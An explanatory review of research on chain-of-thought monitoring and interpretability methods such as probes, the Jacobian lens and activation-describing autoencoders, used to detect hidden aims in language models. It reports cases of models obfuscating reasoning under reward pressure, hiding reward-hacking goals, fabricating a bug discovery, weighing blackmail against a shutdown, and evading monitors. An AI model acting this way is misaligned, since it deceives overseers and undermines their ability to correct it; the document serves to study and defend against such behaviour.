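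Yan and Hewitt also cite a 2026 paper by Hadida and colleagues, which found, according to its title, that obfuscation a model learns from output supervision can generalise to unseen tasks. A developer who trained a model's answers on one subject might therefore make its reasoning about another less informative.

The spread is clearly incomplete in most models, since Young found that their reasoning often mentioned hints that their answers left out. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports a study that also suggests this. Models had to follow an instruction while they reasoned, such as answering a genetics question without using the word "chromosome". Most succeeded less than 10 percent of the time, but the same models followed such instructions 37.8 to 69.3 percent of the time in their final answers. When told to avoid the word "XOR", GPT-5.2 wrote it, noted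 the mistake, and then used it four more times.

Developers work hard to train models to follow instructions in their answers, but these models rarely followed instructions about their reasoning. Training with outcome rewards on checkable tasks reduced models' control over their reasoning by more than a factor of ten. This low control is only partly reassuring, because a model that can't steer its reasoning can still write useless reasoning. DeepSeek R1 had the lowest control score, 0.1 percent, and was one of the models whose text was often illegible. Astra's much greater control also shows that later models need not share this limitation.

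### Grading the reasoning itself

A developer who dislikes what a model writes in its chain of thought could score that text directly during training. Baker and colleagues' *CoT Monitoring* (2025) is the standard warning against this. It found that penalising bad reasoning can teach a model to write innocent-looking reasoning while still misbehaving.

The effect of rewarding or penalizing a model's stated reasoning depends on how that reward relates to the reward for results. Imagine a programming task on which cheating always passes the tests and earns 1 point, while honest work passes 40 percent of the time and earns 0.4 on average. If a grader deducts half a point from any reasoning that mentions cheating, open cheating earns 0.5 and silent cheating still earns 1. Silent cheating would also earn the most under a larger deduction. If the developer repairs the tests so that cheating earns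 nothing, honest work earns the most and there is no misconduct left to hide. If the grader only gives a bonus for writing in English, all three kinds of attempt can earn it equally, so their ranking doesn't change.

Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues named these three relations in the title of a 2026 paper, *Aligned, orthogonal or in-conflict*. Yan and Hewitt cite it for the finding that reasoning can become obfuscated when its reward conflicts with the reward for the output. The toy case suggests a general rule that scoring the reasoning is harmless as long as the score doesn't punish an accurate account of something the answer reward encourages. But a developer who doesn't know about a loophole can't tell whether a score punishes accurate accounts of it. A penalty for "unprofessional" reasoning might look unrelated to the task and still fall mainly on attempts that describe a shortcut. The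 rule does allow scores that favour accurate reasoning.

Many developers avoid the risk by keeping the reasoning away from whatever calculates the reward. OpenAI said in guidelines for safer training, published on September 29, 2026, that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The guidelines cover only the reinforcement learning stage.

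Companies have found this rule hard to keep. In *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, from May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that graders had seen the reasoning during some training of its recent models, though not GPT-5.5. The company found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. It kept its policy against grading reasoning because it expects that enough such pressure would reduce monitorability. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, mostly agreed with that analysis in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

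Redwood was harsher about Anthropic. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* recounts how a technical error exposed about 8 percent of chains of thought to the reward function during the training of Claude Mythos. The same error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time. An earlier error had exposed a much smaller number in Opus 4.6, and Redwood argues that Anthropic should have reworked its process then. Exposure doesn't prove damage, as OpenAI's case suggests. But outsiders who rely on a company's statement that it does not train on the reasoning also rely on the company to notice when it has.

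Even a developer who follows the rule perfectly may put some pressure on the text. *On Thinkish, Neuralese, and the End of Readable Reasoning* describes a company that only reads the reasoning, sees a model planning to deceive a user, and changes the training data in response. Because this fixes only the problems that show up in the text, over many rounds it favours models whose faults don't appear there. The pressure is far weaker than a penalty on every attempt, since people apply it a few times per model rather than millions of times. It is hard to see how a company could avoid it without ignoring evidence of misbehaviour.

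### What keeps the text informative

Several things counteract these effects. If wording doesn't affect the reward, training doesn't particularly push models away from the ordinary meanings they learned from human writing. When a model has to write out steps to solve a task, the task constrains part of what it writes. And when developers don't let graders see the reasoning, they remove the strongest incentive for models to disguise it.

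These may preserve a good deal in practice. OpenAI concluded in 2025 that reinforcement learning at the scale of its frontier models did not appear to meaningfully degrade monitorability. This need not conflict with the results from faulty rewards, because the two kinds of test measure different things. OpenAI's evaluations relied partly on planted hints, and Yan and Hewitt point out that a monitor can succeed at such tests by matching the hint in the prompt to a mention of it in the text. Biases learned in training leave no such hint in the prompt, so a model could do well on these tests while its reasoning omits those biases.

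OpenAI's more recent models have also weakened the reassurance. Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, and according to Inc. Russia, OpenAI names training methods as one cause of its models' less transparent reasoning. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that OpenAI's tests found the newer GPT-6.2 Astra even better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some cases. These findings don't show how much of the decline comes from the reward and how much from the models' growing ability to reason without words. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company now evaluates monitorability during training as well as before deployment, so it should at least be able to see when during a training run the reasoning becomes less useful.

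Hiding the reasoning from graders does not fix a faulty reward for the answer, and in Yan and Hewitt's experiments that fault alone was enough to cause the problem. Under the September guidelines, developers should separately clean up their training tasks and penalise attempts to exploit them. Yan and Hewitt found that copies trained with the correct reward rarely misbehaved, so correcting the reward removes the bad behaviour along with the reason to misdescribe it. But they also think nobody can check complex tasks perfectly, so some models will keep learning things from their rewards that appear in neither the prompt nor the reasoning.

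## Reading and changing the internals

If a model has learned to rate Gemini's answers above Claude's, that preference may never appear in its explanations, but something in its network must still produce the difference in scores. Anyone with access to the weights can look for the cause. Bau distinguishes between what information a network holds and which of it the network uses. Researchers study the first by reading activations, and the second by changing activations and checking whether the output changes.

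### What a probe can find

A probe reads one property from a model's activations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number in the activation *h* by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

Here *w* is the list of weights, *b* is a constant, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Suppose an activation has three numbers, (2, −1, 0.5), and a probe for whether the user is a woman has weights (1, 0.5, −1) and *b* = 0. The total is 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the probe gives a 73 percent probability that the user is a woman. To find good weights, a researcher records activations from many conversations with users whose sex is known, then adjusts *w* and *b* until the probabilities fit those records.

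In his conversation with Mounk, Bau described how Yida Chen, working with Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas at Harvard, used probes to test whether a model forms an idea of who is talking to it. The team trained probes for properties such as the user's age, sex, education and income. Probes in the right part of the network were fairly accurate, and Bau said a model seems to have a sense of the user within a few words.

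As with Goodfire's probes, such a result is evidence about the model only if the probe did little of the inference itself. A large network used as a probe could guess a user's sex from vocabulary and subject matter alone. A linear probe only takes a weighted sum, so it can't combine clues in complicated ways. When it succeeds, the information must already be in a form that a sum can pick up. For Bau, the clearest case would be a single neuron that takes one value for women and another for men.

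Even a simple probe can learn the wrong feature. If the women in the training conversations asked about nursing more often than the men did, the probe's weights may track nursing rather than the user's sex. Testing the probe on women who ask about engines would expose that mistake. Passing that test wouldn't show that the model uses the information, which may, as Bau put it, just be hanging around.

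Activations can also hold information that never appears in any text. Bau and his co-authors trained a language model only on written records of moves in Othello games. Each move turns over some of the opponent's pieces, and the records don't show which ones. The researchers still found a representation of the whole board in the model's activations.

### Halfway through a translation

To train a probe, a researcher has to decide in advance what it should look for and have labelled examples of it. The logit lens requires neither. At its last layer, a model multiplies the activation by a matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same matrix to an activation from an earlier layer, to show what the model would output if it stopped there. Bau counts it as a very simple probe that can't overfit, because it isn't trained.

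His example is the Spanish word *gato*, "cat", which is also *gato* in Portuguese. A model translating it could copy the word across, or it could represent its meaning and then produce the Portuguese word for that meaning. The output is the same either way, so the text doesn't show which happened. With the logit lens, *gato* disappears about halfway through the model's fifty or so layers, and the highest-scoring words become "feline" or "cat" in English, and sometimes the Chinese for "cat". *Gato* returns only towards the end. The model seems to pass through a representation of the concept that belongs to neither Spanish nor Portuguese.

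Researchers at Anthropic identified parts of models, called induction heads, that copy text word for word, and Bau described a parallel set that copies meaning. The second set can rewrite a piece of code as a different program that does the same job, or translate text into Japanese when the context calls for it.

The logit lens can misread earlier layers, because the matrix *W* fits the last layer and a network may store the same concept differently earlier on. For example, an activation might have only two numbers, where *W* uses the first as the score for "dog" and the second as the score for "cat". If layer 20 stores "cat" in the first position, an activation of (3, 0) there means "cat", but the logit lens will give "dog".

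### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for this by measuring how each layer's activations affect what the model eventually writes. Their method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, has four steps:

1. Run the model on an ordinary text. Take the activation *h*(*l*, *t*) at layer *l* and position *t*, and calculate how much each number in the final activation would change if each number in *h*(*l*, *t*) changed very slightly. Do this for the final activation at position *t* and at every later position *t′*. The table of these rates of change is a Jacobian.
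2. Average the tables over all the positions and over many texts, to get one table for the layer: *J*ₗ = E[∂*h*(final, *t′*) / ∂*h*(*l*, *t*)].
3. To read a new activation *h* from that layer, multiply it by the average table and then apply the model's own final steps: lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* · norm(*J*ₗ*h*)). Here "norm" rescales the numbers as the model normally would, and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities.
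4. Sort the vocabulary by probability and look at the top of the list.

In the two-number example, the average table would swap the positions, turning (3, 0) into (0, 3), and *W* would then correctly give "cat". The logit lens is the case where *J*ₗ makes no change.

In a single text, the idea of a spider may push the model towards "eight" or "web", depending on the sentence. Averaging over a thousand varied texts largely cancels those effects and leaves a general tendency to output "spider" if the occasion arises. Including later positions matters too, as Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, explains in his contribution to Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A model that has just processed the name "Michael Jordan" retrieves the fact that he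 played basketball, although "basketball" is unlikely to be the next word. A lens that covered only the next word would tend to miss that fact.

Gurnee and colleagues compared methods on six sets of prompts for which they knew what intermediate idea the model should need. The J-lens found the idea more reliably than the logit lens on all six, though only modestly so on two. The tuned lens did worst. Researchers train it to predict the model's final output from each layer, so it tends to skip the intermediate steps. On a question that required the model to think of Mars before answering "red", the tuned lens gave "red" from about 38 percent of the way through the network. The J-lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red". Powerful probes are hard to interpret for the same reason, since training them to get the answer right can hide how the model reached it.

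Each token in the vocabulary has a J-lens vector, a direction in the activations that tends to make the model say that token at some point. The J-space is the set of all activations that result from adding together a few of these vectors, usually no more than 25, in positive amounts. It isn't a separate region of the network. There are more J-lens vectors than numbers in an activation, so without the limit on how many to use, adding them together could generally produce any activation.

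In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main model in the study, J-lens readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. From roughly 38 to 92 percent of the way through, they often name abstract ideas, and after that they predict the next token. The roughly 25 vectors typically active at once in the middle layers account for less than 10 percent of the variation in the activations, so the great majority of what the network represents lies outside the J-space.

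### Results that the model doesn't write

One test asked Sonnet 4.5 to copy a sentence about a crooked painting while working out 3² − 2 in its head. The copied text was ordinary, but in the middle of the word "crookedly" the J-lens gave "arithmetic" in the earlier layers, then "nine" and then "seven" in later ones. When Claude Opus 4.5 had to complete "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7 =", 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the J-lens's list at successively later layers, following the order of the calculation.

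To check whether the model relied on such values, Gurnee and colleagues swapped one concept for another. If an activation contains 4 units of the "spider" vector and 0.5 units of "ant", the swap changes these to 0.5 units of "spider" and 4 of "ant" and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", which doesn't mention spiders, the swap changed the model's top answer from 8 to 6. Over 50 prompts with one hidden step each, swapping concepts produced the answer that matched the new concept 70 percent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 percent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

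Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the "spider" swap worked only because the "spider" vector contained some "8", in which case it would replace one answer with another without involving a reasoning step. They swapped the answers directly at different depths. If this explanation were right, both swaps should work in the same layers. The swap of the intermediate idea took effect about 17 percent earlier, which suggests that the model represented "spider" before "8".

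The method also gives a causal version of Bau's cat example. The researchers asked the model in Chinese for the opposite of "small", and the lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" in the middle layers. When they replaced these with "long" and "longer", the answer changed from the Chinese for "big" to the Chinese for "long". Nanda finds it plausible, but not established, that the model works in English. The vectors for a word in two languages may be very similar, and English words could rank higher just because their vectors are larger.

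### What the lens showed in safety tests

Anthropic has used the J-lens in its safety tests. In one, Sonnet 4.5 plays an AI assistant with access to a company's email. It learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to decommission the assistant that day. As Sonnet 4.5 read the emails about the affair, before it had written anything, the lens's top words included "leverage" and "scandal". When it read the decommissioning notice, they included "threat", "survival" and "shutdown".

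In another test, an automated auditor gave Opus 4.5 invented search results about Anthropic disbanding its interpretability team. The model ignored them and reported made-up research progress. The lens gave "fake", "injection" and "fraud" on the invented text, which suggests that the model had taken it for a prompt injection, an attempt to manipulate it through material it reads. In a third case, Opus 4.6 failed to find a software bug and decided to plant one and present it as a discovery. The lens gave "panic" at the comma where the model changed course and "fake" on the word "add", before the model had written anything that suggested deception.

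These lists do not show how the model was using the concepts in them, as Chalmers warned. Just before the model's turn in the email test, the list also contained "assassination" and "murder", yet Sonnet 4.5 did not attempt even blackmail in any of 180 runs of the scenario. The words might belong to a plan, to a plan the model had rejected, or to its idea of what kind of story this was.

Models with a known fault offer a better check, because researchers can compare them with a copy that lacks the fault. Gurnee and colleagues looked at a model trained to cater to the biases of the automated graders used in training, and to hide that aim from users. At the start of its replies, "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words even when the request was unrelated, such as a multiplication problem. Neither word ever appeared in a copy without the hidden aim, and the logit lens found neither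 in the faulty model.

This is a strong result for the lens, with two reservations. The researchers knew the aim and counted two words that matched it, while an auditor would have had to notice those words among more ordinary ones such as "assistant" and "chat". Nanda was impressed by the finding, but suspects that such artificial training can make a model think about its special subject all the time. A fault that a model acquires in normal training might show up less clearly.

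A second faulty model had learned to cheat on programming tasks. When it was asked for a routine function to check credit card numbers, the readings from its internals included "fake", "secretly" and "trick", while those from the healthy copy included "code" and "request". But these words were already common after the model had read documents describing how to cheat and before it had practised cheating on any task, so they may reflect what it had read as much as what it intended to do.

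### Ideas without a word of their own

The J-lens can only name ideas that have a single token in the vocabulary. "Prompt injection" appears as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to put them together. The lens also can't show how ideas relate. A list with "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show that the spider has eight legs. Some lists make no sense at all.

Failed swaps may show how much this matters. Gurnee and colleagues replaced one item with another across sixteen kinds of question. If they swapped "France" for "China", for example, the model should give China's capital, language or continent. The swap worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. Swaps between countries worked most often and swaps between number words least often. Most failures occurred when the original word had barely registered in the lens before the swap. Either the model handles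 small numbers outside the J-space, or it represents them in a form that the tokens for number words don't match.

Nanda and two junior researchers, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, tried the method on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model that is weaker than the Claude models in the study. Their results were mixed:

| Experiment | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Swapping an item that the model is about to name | Weak effect in the expected direction |
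| Holding an idea in mind while copying text | Moderate success |
| Finding and swapping ideas shared between languages | Replicated |
| Hidden step in a factual question | Swapping the step worked, but swapping the answer always worked better |
| Planned rhymes and mental arithmetic | Failed |

The row on factual questions is the most problematic, because it doesn't rule out the sceptic's objection, which the earlier timing had ruled out for Claude. Nanda thinks this is because Qwen could answer only easy questions, with pairs such as France and Paris whose vectors are closely related. He says the failures on rhymes and arithmetic may have come from his team's mistakes or the model's limited ability. He still considers the main claim replicated, partly because he already expected models to keep intermediate results in some such form. The open-model data alone would justify somewhat less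 confidence.

An unexpected finding came from Qwen, whose vocabulary includes many Chinese tokens. A single one can mean "what does this mean" or "this sentence". These tokens came up after ambiguous text, such as a line that might be prose or the start of a poem. When the team pushed the activations away from them, the model was less likely to spot a pun. When told that a boiled egg every morning is hard to beat, it ordinarily recognised the joke, but in one steered run it praised the nutritional value of eggs. The team chose these prompts by hand, and removing the tokens' directions had little effect. If the finding holds up, English-based models may represent the same idea without researchers seeing it, because English has no single token for it.

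Nanda expects the J-lens to be moderately useful for suggesting explanations of odd behaviour, and less useful for confirming them. He thinks it will miss important things and produce many false positives. One advantage is that it takes little data and computing time to build. Ten short texts give nearly as good a lens as a thousand, and his team built one for a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters in about an hour on eight high-end chips.

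### Turning activations into sentences

A description in full sentences could express relations that a list of words leaves out. To generate such descriptions, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) developed natural language autoencoders, which they describe in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. An autoencoder compresses something and then tries to rebuild it. Here the compressed form is ordinary text:

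1. A language model called the verbaliser receives an activation *h* from the model under study and writes a description, *d*.
2. A second language model, the reconstructor, sees only *d* and produces an activation, *ĥ*.
3. The score is the similarity between *ĥ* and *h*. Reinforcement learning adjusts both language models to raise it.

According to Anthropic, the descriptions are uninformative and the rebuilt activations are inaccurate at first, but both improve with training. Nobody has to label activations or decide in advance what to look for. Any detail that helps the reconstructor is worth including in the description.

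A description can still score well without being true. Suppose the activation comes from a loan application by a nurse in Leeds, and the verbaliser writes that the applicant is a nurse in Manchester. If the reconstructor would produce almost the same activation from either city, the error barely lowers the score, so training does little to remove it. Outcome rewards leave false sentences in a chain of thought for much the same reason. Gurnee and colleagues therefore warn that methods which describe activations in free text carry an added risk of confabulation, meaning statements with no basis in the activation.

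A researcher could test a doubtful sentence by deleting it and rebuilding the activation from the remaining text. If the result is just as similar to the original activation, the sentence contributed nothing. If it is less similar, the sentence carried some information, but possibly not what a person would take it to mean. Two models trained together could in principle develop a phrase that is useful to both but misleads other readers.

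The website Noqta reports Anthropic's results from using the method in its audit of Opus 4.6. The descriptions indicated that the model suspected a test, without writing so, in about 16 percent of tasks involving destructive code and 26 percent of prompts from a coding benchmark, but in under 1 percent of real conversations that users had agreed to share. The contrast is reassuring because a verbaliser that produced reports of suspicion at random would have produced them in real conversations too. But benchmark prompts look like tests, and a verbaliser might mention testing for that reason alone, whether or not the model suspected it.

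Nanda isn't fully convinced that these descriptions are a good way to detect such suspicions. He gives some weight to cases where they agree with the J-lens, though he notes that both methods depend on how the model represents its vocabulary. They could therefore make some of the same mistakes.

### Flipping the applicant's sex

In Bau's loan case, the model tells a woman whose application it has rejected that it doesn't know her sex. If a probe finds that information in the model's activations, the reply is wrong about what information the model has. The reply could still be right in implying that her sex did not affect the decision, which may have depended only on her debts.

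To settle that, an overseer has to intervene. Patching replaces an activation with one from another run, in this case perhaps from a man's application. That would bring across his income and job as well, so a difference in the decision would prove little. A narrower method changes only the direction that represents sex. If *u* is that direction, scaled to length 1, and *m* is the midpoint between the average values for women and men along it, the flipped activation is

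*h′* = *h* − 2(*u* · *h* − *m*)*u*

Suppose women average 3 along this direction and men average −1, so the midpoint is 1. An applicant at 3.5 is 2.5 above the midpoint, and the formula moves her to −1.5, which is 2.5 below it. Everything at right angles to *u* stays the same. The overseer then lets the model finish its decision and compares the new decision with the original.

In a hypothetical test on 1,000 women, the model approves 610 applications as they stand and 655 after the flip. The overseer should also make a change of the same size in a random direction, since any disturbance might alter a few decisions. If that leads to 612 approvals, the flip produces 43 more than the random change, so the model does use the applicant's sex, even if it tells the overseer otherwise.

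An overseer could also edit the application, as with the men and women in GPT-5.2's car dilemma. Bau prefers the internal flip for cases such as a patient with a ten-megabyte medical history, where clues to the patient's sex appear throughout. One change to the activations can, at least in principle, replace the model's overall impression without changing the rest of the record. The drawback is that the model ends up in a somewhat unnatural state, in which it treats a patient as a man but can still read about her pregnancy.

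A flip that changes decisions may have altered more than the applicant's sex. The direction *u* is derived from examples, and if women in those examples more often worked part-time, *u* may partly represent working hours. If the flip changes no decisions, the model may still be unfair. Later layers can infer the applicant's sex again from the first name, undoing the overseer's change. Gurnee and colleagues dealt with this kind of recovery in their own tests by holding the relevant values fixed at every layer and position. The model might also penalise career breaks without using sex at all, which would harm women just as much, and the flip would not detect this.

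### Held but not used, used but not seen

Bau's loan case is hypothetical and has no figures. Gurnee and colleagues ran an experiment of the same form, with a passage's language in place of the applicant's sex. They gave Sonnet 4.5 eight passages, each followed by different tasks, and swapped the passage's language for another in the J-space. When they swapped "Spanish" for "French" on a Spanish passage, the model named the language as French. Asked for a famous author in that language, it gave Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. Across all eight passages, answers to these two kinds of question matched the swapped-in language almost every time.

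Two other tasks were largely unaffected. The model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected an inserted French sentence. "Spanish" was just as prominent in the lens during these tasks as during the others. To continue in Spanish, the model needed information about the language, so it must have drawn on a representation outside the J-space. The lens therefore gave the same reading whether or not the model used the information behind that reading to produce its answer.

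The opposite case, in which a model uses information that the lens doesn't show, is more troubling for an overseer. To break lines at the right width, a model has to keep track of how many characters it has written. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage, it was using this count, but no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping any count in the forties for one in the sixties left the line break where it was. When the researchers asked how long the line was, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65.

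Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the J-space carries what a model needs for reports and for unfamiliar combinations of steps, while well-practised operations can run without it. They accept that a harmful behaviour could become automatic in the same way. This is a real possibility for the loan model, because training on millions of applications gives it that sort of practice. If "female" never appeared in the lens, the overseer would know that the applicant's sex wasn't in the part of the computation the model could most easily report, but it might still be affecting decisions.

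A related experiment shows that a small part of a probe may have most of the effect on a model's answer. For 90 questions with a hidden step, Gurnee and colleagues built a simple probe for the unspoken idea, such as China, and split it into the part inside the J-space and the part outside. The part inside carried roughly 10 to 15 percent of the probe's variation, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61 percent of trials. Swapping the part outside did so in 28 percent of trials, and in 6 percent when the researchers also stopped the idea from re-entering the J-space. An overseer who flipped the wrong part of a probe for sex could easily conclude that a biased model was fair.

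### Removing a suspicion

Overseers often need to know whether a model behaves well only because it suspects a test. Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail in the email scenario, but in 71 percent of the runs it wrote that the situation was a test, and the lens had shown "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt. Gurnee and colleagues therefore used ablation, which removes a component from the activations instead of exchanging it. They removed the directions for 28 tokens such as "fake", "scenario" and "simulation", and ran the scenario another 180 times. The model mentioned a test in 3 percent of the 180 runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180 runs, or 7 percent.

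Nanda questions what the ablation removed. Taking out the direction for "fake" makes the model less likely to think of the scenario as fake, but also less likely to write the word. The model's later reasoning depends on whether it has written that it is in a test. Banning the words from its output might therefore have had a similar effect, without changing any suspicion the model didn't write down.

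He still expects that there is a real effect, because the unaltered model didn't attempt blackmail in any of the roughly 52 original runs in which it wrote nothing about a test. At a rate of 7 percent, it would have done so in about four of them. But four is a small number, and the runs in which a model doesn't mention a test may differ from the rest in other ways. Banning words about a test from the output and leaving the activations alone would be a more direct check.

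The model did not attempt blackmail in the other 167 altered runs, and in most of them it gave an ethical reason for refusing. Its good behaviour in this scenario evidently didn't depend only on suspicion.

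## Does inspection find what words miss?

Correctly identifying a model's hidden aim from its internals adds little if the overseer could have learned it by asking. To find out how much access to internals helps, researchers plant an aim, a bias or a rule in a model and compare how well investigators with different tools can find it. The researchers know what they planted, so they can check the investigators' answers.

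### An audit by human teams

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to have a goal and conceal it, then gave the model to four teams who didn't know the goal. Three teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Nanda told the podcast 80,000 Hours that only some of the researchers could use a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into features. A team with the tool won. Its one member in New York finished before the others, on the Pacific coast, had started work, so the others formed a separate team, which did less well.

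The audit shows that people with access to internals can find a concealed aim, sometimes quickly. It doesn't show how much the autoencoder contributed, because four teams are too few to separate the tool's effect from its users' skill. The colleagues who started late presumably had the same tool.

People also can't repeat an audit once they know the answer, so later studies have used AI agents as investigators. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave agents the model from the 2025 audit and a verbaliser's descriptions of its activations. These agents were better at finding the root cause of the model's behaviour than agents without the descriptions. They could also succeed without the data that had trained the goal into the model, which earlier auditing agents had needed. Outside auditors are unlikely to have a company's training data, so this may be the more useful result for them.

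### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger test from Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model. They chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering every user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. They trained each behaviour into some models with example conversations and into others with 40,000 invented documents describing it. They then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods, which made 56 models in all.

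The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model it was investigating, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. The researchers ran it 16 times for each model and tool.

| Investigator's tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many varied prompts for which the investigator's side wrote the first words of the reply | 51.6% |
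| Chat, plus many varied prompts that made the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many varied passages of plain text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus changing the activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools did not use the model's internals. In each case, a second model wrote the prompts and returned all the results to the investigator. When the investigator had to write its own prompts for these tools, it did no better than with ordinary chat.

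Tools that used internals raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent when the researchers had instilled the behaviour with documents and used the weaker training against confessing. The tools made almost no difference for models trained on conversations. With the stronger training against confessing, investigators with internal tools did 3 to 4 points worse than investigators who only chatted.

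More information made the results worse because the agent followed false leads. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time on those. In other cases, the agent didn't use a good lead. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that fitted only the tests. The autoencoder showed features related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues think that more capable agents may use the tools better, so the figures probably understate what a skilled person could do with these tools.

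Results varied widely between models. For a model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with the autoencoder, and 15 with each of two questioning tools. It succeeded in 14 with an activation oracle, which is a language model that answers questions about activations. When the model that favoured Anthropic's researchers had to write the user's messages, it revealed this preference by inventing users who worked at Anthropic. None of the internal tools helped with that model.

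Questioning succeeded partly because of how the researchers planted the behaviours. Asking a model to continue plain text worked in 86.6 percent of runs on the easiest group, which had learned from documents describing the behaviour. Such a model can reveal the behaviour by producing more text of the same kind. A bias learned from a faulty reward comes with no such documents. On the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confessing, the average success rate was 22.2 percent, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

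### When the explanation is true, missing or false

The models in AuditBench all concealed something. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) varied the honesty of models' explanations to test when inspecting internals reveals anything the explanations don't. They trained 720 small models, each with its own rule for answering yes or no to a case described by ten facts. In one scenario, a model might break a safety policy when oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. A third of the models also learned to state their true rule, another third learned to state a false rule that used entirely different facts, and the rest were not trained to explain themselves.

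The investigator, GPT-5.1, saw ten cases with the model's decisions and, in most conditions, one more source of information. It wrote down the rule it thought the model was following, and GPT-4.1 applied that rule to 90 new cases. The table shows the percentage of the model's decisions in those new cases that GPT-4.1 predicted correctly.

| Extra information | No training in explaining | True explanations | False explanations |
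|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's explanations | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

When the explanations were true, asking did at least as well as any internal tool. When they were false, asking did slightly worse than having no extra information, while two internal tools, gradients and relevance patching, gave a modest improvement. Gradients measure how much the model's preference for "yes" over "no" would change if each fact in the input changed slightly, and relevance patching refines this method. The other internal tools gave no reliable benefit in any of the three groups.

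Zhong and colleagues traced the difference to what each tool's scores depended on. Whether a fact was part of the rule explained 56 percent of the variation in relevance patching's scores, but only 2 percent for the logit lens. Another 47 percent of the variation in the lens's scores depended on which fact it was. In a car-buying scenario, the lens might give colour a high score because the input mentions colour, whether or not colour affects the model's choice. This is Bau's distinction between information a network holds and information it uses, and most of the tools detected only the first.

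The paper also derives a limit on what any internal tool can add:

maximum gain in accuracy ≤ √(½ × *I*)

Here *I* is the amount of information, in natural units, that the tool's output adds about the model's next answer once the investigator has the new case, the example decisions and the explanation. If *I* is 0.02, the tool can add at most √0.01, or 10 percentage points. If a true explanation already gives the investigator all the information about that answer, *I* is zero and the tool adds nothing.

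Two details make the advantage of internals look even smaller. First, a simple program with no access to internals searched for decision trees that fitted the ten examples, and it predicted 77.1, 76.3 and 78.5 percent of decisions in the three groups. Knowing the form of the rule helped about as much as gradients did, though an overseer of a real model seldom knows the form. Second, the investigators couldn't choose their cases. An overseer who suspects that logging matters can switch it on and run the case again, which gives much of the same information as a gradient. But internals helped most when examples were scarce. With only three examples and no true explanation to read, relevance patching led by about 10 points, and the lead shrank as the number of examples grew.

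Zhong and colleagues argue that tools which fail in such a simple setting are unlikely to work on real audits. That conclusion may be too strong for the autoencoder and circuit tracing, which relied on ready-made components for Gemma models. Those components may contain no feature for a rule the researchers added later. But the investigators also had an AI coding agent spend about 25 hours trying 78 ways to improve the method, and it gained only 1 or 2 points over relevance patching.

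### Probes and text monitors

An overseer can't audit every conversation a model has with users, but can run a monitor on each one. The monitor may be a probe on the model's activations or a second model that reads the text.

The biggest difference is the amount of computation. A linear probe on an activation of 4,096 numbers needs 4,096 multiplications for each token, while a second model with 10 billion weights needs roughly 10 billion, or about 2.4 million times as many. Nanda points out that a company must double its budget for running a model if the model becomes twice as expensive to run, whereas a probe is cheap enough to use every time.

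The evidence on accuracy is more mixed. Nanda's team trained probes to detect harmful requests and tested them on new kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts that trick a model into complying. The jailbreaks worked, but the models' activations still showed that they had recognised the requests as harmful. When his interviewer cited a success rate of 99.9 percent, Nanda replied that this was technically true but less impressive than it sounds. The probes detected what the user wanted rather than what the model intended, and few people had yet had a chance to fool them.

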